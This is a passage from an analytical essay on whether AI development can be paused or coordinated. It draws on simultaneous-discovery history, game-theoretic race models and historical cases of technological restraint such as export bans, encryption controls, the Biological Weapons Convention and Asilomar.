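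The word "eventually" sets no date, so a ban that lasted two hundred years and then failed would be consistent with the conjecture. The condition that development efforts do not cease is harder to interpret. If civilization collapses or gives up research altogether, the conjecture plainly makes no prediction. But if people give up one field and continue with all the others, the condition, taken literally, still holds. Better chips, mathematics and neuroscience would then make the forbidden technology easier to build with every decade until somebody built it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent the Singularity permanently.

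One could instead apply the condition to each field separately. The conjecture would then be only that people get what is possible if they never stop trying, which few opponents of AI would deny.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contrast Bostrom's caution with Vinge's certainty. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom said the arrival of a "posthuman" future depends on whether technological development continues and whether superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini also point out that believing in a transformative AI creates pressure to be the first to build it. Predicting that such an AI is inevitable can therefore help bring it about.

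Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge is hard to take away once people have it, but attention can be redirected, because researchers go where there are salaries, equipment and legal permission to work.

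### Multiples among AI companies

AI companies now make simultaneous discoveries too. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their AI models, that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. As the table grows, the work needed to calculate the determinant grows at a manageable rate, but the proofs show that the work needed for the permanent does not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the two releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

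Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for more than forty years when two companies published proofs within a day of each other. Neither company seems to have been far ahead, though they may not have found their proofs on the same day, since a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish when its rival does.

On 5 December 2026 the same two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses were the same. They told the US government before the public, and are keeping their methods secret. The determinists can cite this as a dangerous kind of discovery that two companies made at about the same time.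 Their critics can reply that both companies then held back the details, which was fairly easy to arrange because only two were involved.

Other developers are not far behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the leaders' scores on its index of benchmarks. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still only months behind. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

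A gap of a few months confirms that one developer can cause little delay by itself. It is weaker evidence that followers would make the same advances independently. Unlike Hall and Héroult, they can study what the leader has released, read its papers and hire its former staff. The gap therefore measures how quickly followers advance behind a leader, and they might be slower without one.

### Removing an inventor and removing an input

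A simultaneous discovery is a kind of natural experiment that suggests what would have happened without one of the inventors. Gray's 1876 filing is good evidence that the world would have had the telephone at about the same time without Bell. It isn't evidence of what would have happened without electrical engineering, or if every government had banned telephones.

Losing one of many teams can delay an invention far less than losing something all the teams need. Suppose ten teams are trying to make the same invention. Each would take twenty years on average alone, and its chance of success is constant over time. The first team then succeeds after two years on average. If one team gives up, the average wait rises to about two years and three months. If all ten continue but lose something they need, and so work at a tenth of their former speed, the wait rises to twenty years. Even if history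 contained many cases of ten teams close together in pursuit of the same invention, those cases would be evidence only about the effect of losing one team.

Potter explains multiples by arguing that inventors draw on the same pool of technologies, materials and capabilities, so they arrive at similar solutions. But if sharing a pool makes inventors interchangeable, anyone who can close off part of it affects all of them at once. Darwin and Wallace, the standard example of a multiple in science, both came to natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. Wallace's work shows that biologists could have had the theory without Darwin. Kelly is confident that they could have had it without Malthus too. He may be right, but he is guessing about what was in other naturalists' notebooks, whereas we know that Wallace had the theory.

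The GPT-4 example has the same feature. If OpenAI trained the model two years after enough compute became available, then everyone had probably been waiting for compute. If the few makers of advanced chips had sold fewer of them, or governments had limited their sales, GPT-4 and its rivals would presumably have come later.

Inventors also share access to one another's results, which seems to be part of the reason they converge. Clancy reports that after the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% from its pre-war level. The two sides' research topics then drifted further apart each year until the war ended. In the Cold War the separation lasted for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact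 with Soviet mathematicians became easy, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Similarly, a single funder could decide where the transistor industry grew but could not prevent it from growing. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an online version of his chapter, Kelly writes that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. Westinghouse expected no market for it in France and closed the laboratory. The world still got transistors because American companies and the American government kept paying for them.

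Wartime nuclear research is perhaps closest to the present situation, because working out the idea took far less money than building the machine. Kelly relies on the historian Spencer Weart, who studied how secret teams arrived at the "four-factor formula", which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Six teams found it independently, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States. Four treated it as mere theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. Keeping the formula from one team would have achieved nothing. But building a bomb also took uranium, factories and a government willing to pay for them, and most of the teams lacked at least one of these.

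The record of simultaneous discovery has little bearing on whether governments can withhold the inputs to AI.

### Inventions that nobody pursued

Lists of inventions also leave out valuable things that people could have made but did not. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives technical possibility and a market as the two conditions for an invention to happen at all. When either is missing, there is no inventor for historians to count.

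Development can be slow even when both conditions are apparently met. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, but nobody made a serious, high-effort attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. People had noticed for thousands of years that moulds and plants could stop infections, but had made so little use of this that Fleming's observation counted as new. No government had banned the work, and no company had suppressed it. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces on them are weaker than people commonly think.

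The dispute over a halt is largely about delays as long as penicillin's eleven years, so it is a weak reply for a determinist to say that penicillin did eventually arrive. A better reply is that penicillin lacked Merton's second condition. Hardly anyone was working on it, whereas advanced AI has the attention of governments, investors and thousands of researchers. Penicillin shows that great value alone does not guarantee a quick invention, but it doesn't show how to slow down a field that is already crowded.

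In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues point by point. He too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI to work on behalf of individual users instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations developed. Drago replies that the Aztecs had wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but people can push a barrow, and the Incas used llamas as pack animals. He also mentions an astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

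These are good examples against the claim that everyone develops the same things in the same order. They give less support to the idea that a technology can be prevented permanently, since wheels are now common in Mexico and computers are common around the world. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because if a technology fails to appear, a determinist can always say that it offered no decisive advantage or that we have not waited long enough. This seems to me a fair criticism of the general theory. It weakens the prediction about AI less, because Drago and Mechanize have both said in advance that they expect advanced AI to be enormously useful.

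Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded it before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost, as it now does. So people can change the order in which technologies mature, much as Bostrom recommends with differential technological development. But they did it by adding an alternative while coal remained available, and people still burn coal.

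Drago makes a similar point about AI itself. Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and rich donors promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, a billion dollars without expecting a return. He thinks these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That estimate is speculative, but if choices sped up AI at all, different ones could have slowed it down. He also considers skilled researchers the field's scarcest input, and cites Meta's reported offer of over a billion dollars to one person. This point is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research.

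### How competition selects technologies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2015 paper on technological determinism that both sides can be right, each at a different scale. Someone who studies one company or one decade will see people choosing between designs, and sometimes choosing badly. Someone who compares whole societies over centuries will see much less variety, because military and economic competition limits which ways of life can last. Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". A society can reject a technology, but if that technology makes its neighbours richer or stronger, the society may later have to adopt it or submit to them.

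Competition explains the Aztecs' lack of carts better than the technology tree does. The Aztecs could do without carts as long as none of their rivals used them. Then the Spanish arrived with ships, steel and horses as well as wheels, and the Aztecs' preferences no longer mattered much. Competition also fits the case of penicillin, because in the 1930s no country stood to lose a war or a market by leaving Fleming's mould undeveloped.

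If Dafoe is right, the pressure to build a technology comes mainly from rivals who have it or may soon get it, and only indirectly from the technology being possible. The pressure should therefore ease if those rivals stop too.

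## Competition and the incentive to keep going

A developer may be afraid of superintelligence and still race to build it, because it fears a rival's superintelligence more than its own. Vinge assumed that competitive advantage would keep everyone going in this way. Whether such a developer would carry on after its rivals had stopped depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is and how much it expects to lose by coming second.

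At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be so hard if both men mean what they say.

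### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Grace describes an arms race in these terms. A country spends one unit to build weapons, and if it arms alone, it takes ten units from its neighbour. If the neighbour is unarmed, a country that builds gains nine units overall. If the neighbour is armed, a country that builds loses one unit, and a country that doesn't loses ten. Both countries therefore build, and each loses one unit without gaining anything.

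The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter on his own can catch only a hare. Each will stay in the stag hunt if he expects the others to stay, and will go after a hare if he thinks they are about to leave. Both outcomes are stable, in that nobody gains by changing his behaviour alone. The hunters can cooperate without anyone enforcing an agreement, provided they have confidence in each other.

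Grace turns the arms race into a race for AI by adding a chance *d* that everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d* on average, against zero if neither side builds. If the neighbour builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10. When *d* is below 45%, a country should build regardless of what its neighbour does, as in the original arms race. When *d* is above 90%, it should never build, and Grace calls this case a suicide race. Between those values, it should copy its neighbour, which makes the game a stag hunt.

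Grace made up the payoffs, and points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. If disaster means losing 100 units instead of ten, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. On these numbers, a country that puts the risk at 10% should be willing to hold back if its neighbour does.

### A worked example

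Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, here called A and B. A believes that if it builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%, and that if B does, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. To compare A's options we also need to know what it thinks of the worlds in which people survive. Suppose, for illustration, that A values a world order of its own at 1, B's order at 0.3, a mixed order at 0.65 and extinction at 0, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. A's expected values are then:

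| | B races | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| A waits | 0.12 | 0.585 |

If both race, A wins half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and loses half the time, which is worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so it gets 0.31 on average. If A waits while B races, A gets 0.12. If A races alone, it gets 0.5. If both wait, A gets 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585.

A should therefore race if B races and wait if B waits. If B values the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed, the game is a stag hunt. It is stable for both to race or for both to wait, but waiting together is worth nearly twice as much to each of them.

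However, joint waiting beats racing alone by less than 0.1, and this advantage depends on the 10% figure. If the risk under joint waiting is *p*, joint waiting is worth 0.65 × (1 − *p*), which drops below 0.5 once *p* exceeds about 23%. Above that level, racing is best for A whatever B does. Up to about 52%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would prefer joint waiting to a race but each would do better still by racing while the other waits. Beyond 52%, both would prefer a race to joint waiting. A halt is therefore much easier to keep if people expect to use the time to make superintelligence safer.

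Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which A's racing adds to the risk that B's racing already creates, because two projects can fail in different ways. A may then do better to wait even while B races. If so, the only stable outcome is for both to wait.

### When the cautious side can help its rival

In the table, a country that waits while the other races contributes nothing. Grace drops this assumption in two spreadsheet models. In the first, each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and part of its safety work also benefits the other player. In the second, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of safety work is fixed in advance.

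In one setting of the first model, a player's best choice is to go as slowly as possible, even though the conditions seem to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts everything into capability and is somewhat more likely than the cautious player to spoil a good outcome. The player has a 50% chance of winning if it neglects safety, but no chance if it puts everything into safety. Going slowly is still better because half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is worth more than a 50% chance of an unsafe victory for the player.

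This result depends on the rival using the work, and Grace reports that friends raised this objection. She thinks the models are probably not very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up or slow down. Still, the models undermine the common assumption that a player should race if a rival is racing.

### How rivalry wears down safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who have already decided to race and are choosing how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others,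 where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. The model's formulas give the following risks of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
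| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners on safety will help them win. A leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its safety level to stay ahead, while one that sees it has a long lead can be careful. Halving the enmity (*e*) between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances with safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

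In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version with two states. They find that open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because closely matched rivals gain less by cutting corners and states that are far apart learn that they don't need to compete so hard. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That assumption seems more realistic for AI, since several companies run powerful systems long before anyone has won.

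In both models, every team stays in the race. The results are a reason to want fewer and friendlier competitors, but they aren't evidence about whether the competitors would agree to stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing, and varies the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning. If the relative harm is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it is low and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the model produces either a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to, or a lopsided game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the lopsided game, the leader gives up little by being careful, while the laggard can hope to catch up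 only by cutting corners.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this last result. Paired volunteers played companies that chose safe or unsafe development over about ten rounds, and whoever had taken the most steps at the end won. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The players were volunteers in a game, not heads of government, but they faced the same temptation that the model predicts.

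Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all risk, which favours the moratorium they defend. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In the example of A and B, this assumption would mean setting *p* to zero. Their point that states act on the harm they expect holds up better, and it implies that new evidence of danger can change which game states are playing.

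### Players who would race anyway

All of this assumes that the players believe in the danger. Carlsmith warns that a player who does not may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. In the worked example, if A thinks that nobody's superintelligence carries any risk, it expects 0.65 from either a race or joint waiting. Waiting only postpones the benefits, so A has nothing to gain from an agreement.

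A player can also accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general but trust its own engineers. If A puts the risk from its own project below about 42%, with everything else unchanged, racing is its best choice whatever B does. The original figures already include some of this confidence, because each country thinks itself ten percentage points safer than the other, and they cannot both be right. If both accepted that either project carried a 55% risk, joint waiting would remain stable up to a risk of 31% instead of 23%. Independent safety tests could therefore make restraint easier even if they found both projects equally dangerous.

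The person who decides may also gain more from winning than the country or company does. Suppose A's leader would get fame, wealth or power from being first, and so values the mixed order at 0.5 instead of 0.65. Joint waiting is then worth 0.45 to the leader and racing alone is worth 0.5, so the leader races, although A as a whole would do better to wait. Grace mentions other private motives, such as the hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to extend one's own life, and fascination with the problem of building a mind.

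Companies have a similar problem, because they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep improving their technology at a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, a firm will do the work even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk is higher than the gain, it prefers to stop if the rival stops too. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so if a disaster would also kill people who own no shares, the firms become willing to stop much too late for everyone else.

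### More than two players

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. It warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will.

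The relevant count is the number of projects that could have built a frontier system, which excludes most of those 72. Roussel and colleagues justify a model with two states by citing the extreme concentration of computing power and talent. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make models at or near the frontier. He thought the American companies were the easier part of the problem because one law can bind them all.

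Stopping can still be stable with several well-informed players. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends to any number of firms, provided each sees at once when another stops. The last firm still going would want to stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. But the argument fails if even one firm doesn't believe in the danger.

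### Expectations that fulfil themselves

In a stag hunt, a player's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. With the values in the first table, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 69% likely to wait. That threshold rises to about 90% if the risk under joint waiting is 20% instead of 10%. Waiting is also harder to justify with more rivals. Suppose each rival is independently 95% likely to wait, and one defector does as much harm as B would by racing. At the original 10% risk, A should wait if it has seven rivals but race if it has eight.

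Carlsmith concludes that predicting defection can help cause it. If one side's officials say that the other side will obviously race, and they prepare for that, the other side sees the preparations and has less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result by supposing that each firm suspects its rival will never stop. When trust is low enough, even two reasonable firms race until disaster strikes. Being able to see a rival stop usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate. If each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to go first, and a plan to stop together on an agreed date may fail.

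Fear of a rival's progress has driven past races, and sometimes the fear was mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. The mistake does not explain the whole buildup, because the United States went on to build more than a thousand by 1965, after it had learned how few the Soviets had. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take up nuclear research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

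### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

American politicians mostly talk about staying ahead. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Asked about slowing down, President Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and made clear that he meant to keep the lead (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). These remarks fit both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, because waiting while a rival races is a bad choice in either game. Johnson's objection to stopping alone therefore doesn't show what he would want if China stopped too.

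Anthropic hopes to escape the dilemma by widening the US lead over China. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes tighter limits on China's access to chips and to American models, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead could perhaps let the US spend six months making its systems safe. He thought that only convincing evidence of danger to civilization might persuade both countries to stop.

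The plan has some support in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader with a long lead chooses more safety. But it also damages trust, because a country that has just lost access to chips has reason to suspect a rival that then proposes a slowdown. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run *Global Times* said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. According to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, China's foreign ministry said that the American warnings would only disrupt global governance, and the research group Omdia believes Beijing sees them as a bid for advantage.

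Some Chinese objections go beyond distrust. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions adopted "because of one concern or another". Someone who holds this view would presumably not stop even if the Americans did. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may for now see a powerful product where Amodei sees a possible catastrophe.

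In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet that authoritative. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

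## Technologies that were held back and technologies that were not

Governments and scientists have often tried to hold back technologies. Some restraints have held for decades, while others were secretly broken almost immediately. Barnett and colleagues, who argue that full automation will come regardless of what anyone decides, propose a test for predicting the outcome. They write that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs about as little. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power can still burn coal or gas. Restraint may also last when the benefits are slow to arrive, as with human cloning. It fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide.

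They think AI that does entire jobs is this last kind of technology. A cleaning company could give its workers better tools, such as a robotic arm, or it could build a robot that cleans a room alone. With the tools, a person still has to be in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, AI that assists people is therefore no real substitute for AI that replaces them.

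The test is whether people can give up a technology for good. A ban that collapses after thirty years fails this test, even though it would be a complete success for someone who wants to delay the Singularity by thirty years.

### Machinery and encryption

Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which Barnett and colleagues cite, is older than the early nineteenth-century date they give. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists laws on the textile trades that go back to 1695, and by 1786 Parliament had added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, extends the ban on cotton machinery to parts of machines and to "any Models or Plans thereof". Customs officers who seized forbidden tools kept half the proceeds of their sale, which gave them a personal reason to search ships. According to another notice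 in The Gazette, a captain who knowingly let forbidden tools on board forfeited £100. The law also punished anyone who lured skilled workers abroad.

Skilled workers left anyway and took their knowledge with them. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In 1824 Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate but kept the ban on exporting many machines. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, a speaker complained that the most skilful artisans were leaving every day to build abroad the machines Britain refused to sell. Smuggling was easy too. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on *Damming the Flood*, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Parliament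 gave up the ban in 1843.

Britain's ban on exporting cotton machinery lasted about seventy years. It's hard to tell how much it slowed Britain's rivals. Slater's machines in America came about nineteen years after Richard Arkwright's first water-powered mill of 1771, but the American War of Independence and a shortage of capital would have held up American industry in any case.

The United States had a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. Strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets strangers communicate privately without first meeting to exchange a key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that the US government classed encryption products as munitions. In the mid-1990s it refused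 most requests to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tests a million values a second can try them all in under two weeks, but would need more than 2,000 years for a 56-bit key. Critics said the government had set the limit at what its own codebreakers could crack.

In 1993 the White House also sought access to domestic communications by proposing the Clipper Chip, which would have given telephone users strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every key. Industry and privacy groups objected, and the proposal failed after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design in 1994. The export controls lasted longer, although they were hard to apply sensibly. The engineer Phil Karn learned that he could send a book of encryption code abroad but not a floppy disk containing the same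 code. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption. According to a 1998 forecast, the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. In September 1999 the government lifted almost all restrictions on retail products.

Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the plans to store everyone's keys, but the government had been using export controls against mass-market encryption for some two decades. Kehl and colleagues report that many American companies sold weakened versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, thought that the controls probably slowed the spread of encryption even inside the United States, where it was legal, because many firms could not afford to make two versions and so sold Americans the weak one too. Officials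 apparently got the delay they wanted, but they could not recall a program once somebody had posted it on the Internet.

### A treaty broken in secret

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. In July of that year, Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

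The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready to produce weapons if a major war was imminent, and together they could have started making thousands of tons within a year of the order.

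In October 1989 the director of one of the main institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials. Between May 1990 and July 1991 the two governments asked Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the country had breached the Biological Weapons Convention for seventeen years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) says that Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, but Leitenberg says that no outsider knows when, or whether, all of it stopped. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

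The treaty failed badly here, but the case doesn't fit Mechanize's test well either. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and its biological weapons could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska. With nuclear weapons as a substitute, restraint should have been easy. Zilinskas partly explains the programme by the state of Soviet biology, which lagged behind the West. Scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into Soviet laboratories got the money by "playing the military card". A programme can therefore go ahead because it benefits the people who run it, even if it gives their country no great advantage.

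After Nixon's announcement, a double agent run by US agencies kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret programme. The agencies ended the deception by mid-1971. The deception may also have made the treaty look less trustworthy than it was, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

The United States never restarted its biological weapons programme. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that 188 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and finds no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. States have followed the norm against using these weapons much better than the ban on developing them.

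### The pause in genetic engineering

The pause that researchers followed most closely was also one of the shortest. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg agreed to hold off. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes worked and replicated.

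On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all of them complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the work could resume under strict rules.

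The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. Risky experiments required weakened bacteria and safer laboratories, with airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous work. At the middle of three levels of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. No law forced anyone to obey, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily. Experience soon showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

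The pause lasted seven months, from the letter to the conference, and covered only some of the field. It had a clear end because the organizers had asked for a halt only until an international meeting could assess the danger. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on AI has a similar structure, with a safety milestone in place of the meeting.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubts that a conference like Asilomar would settle more recent disputes. In 1974 the warning came from the researchers themselves, and they agreed on rules before a permanent opposition had formed. They also wanted the research to continue and did not want outsiders to write the rules. Later controversies involve economic self-interest and conflicts over values that a conference cannot resolve. AI certainly involves economic self-interest. AI companies have investors, customers and debts, whereas no biotechnology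 industry stood to lose money from a pause in 1974.

### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human beings, including Britain in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In almost thirty years no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

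Countries hardly pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though either might make them more competitive, and they reached this position without an explicit agreement. Grace finds this striking. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. Their argument is stronger. A government that had cloned its best physicists in 1998 would now have a few people in their late twenties, who might not have become physicists. Few people have a strong reason to want a clone when they can have children in other ways. Cloning is therefore evidence that a taboo can hold without a treaty when the temptation is weak, but not evidence of what happens when the temptation is strong.

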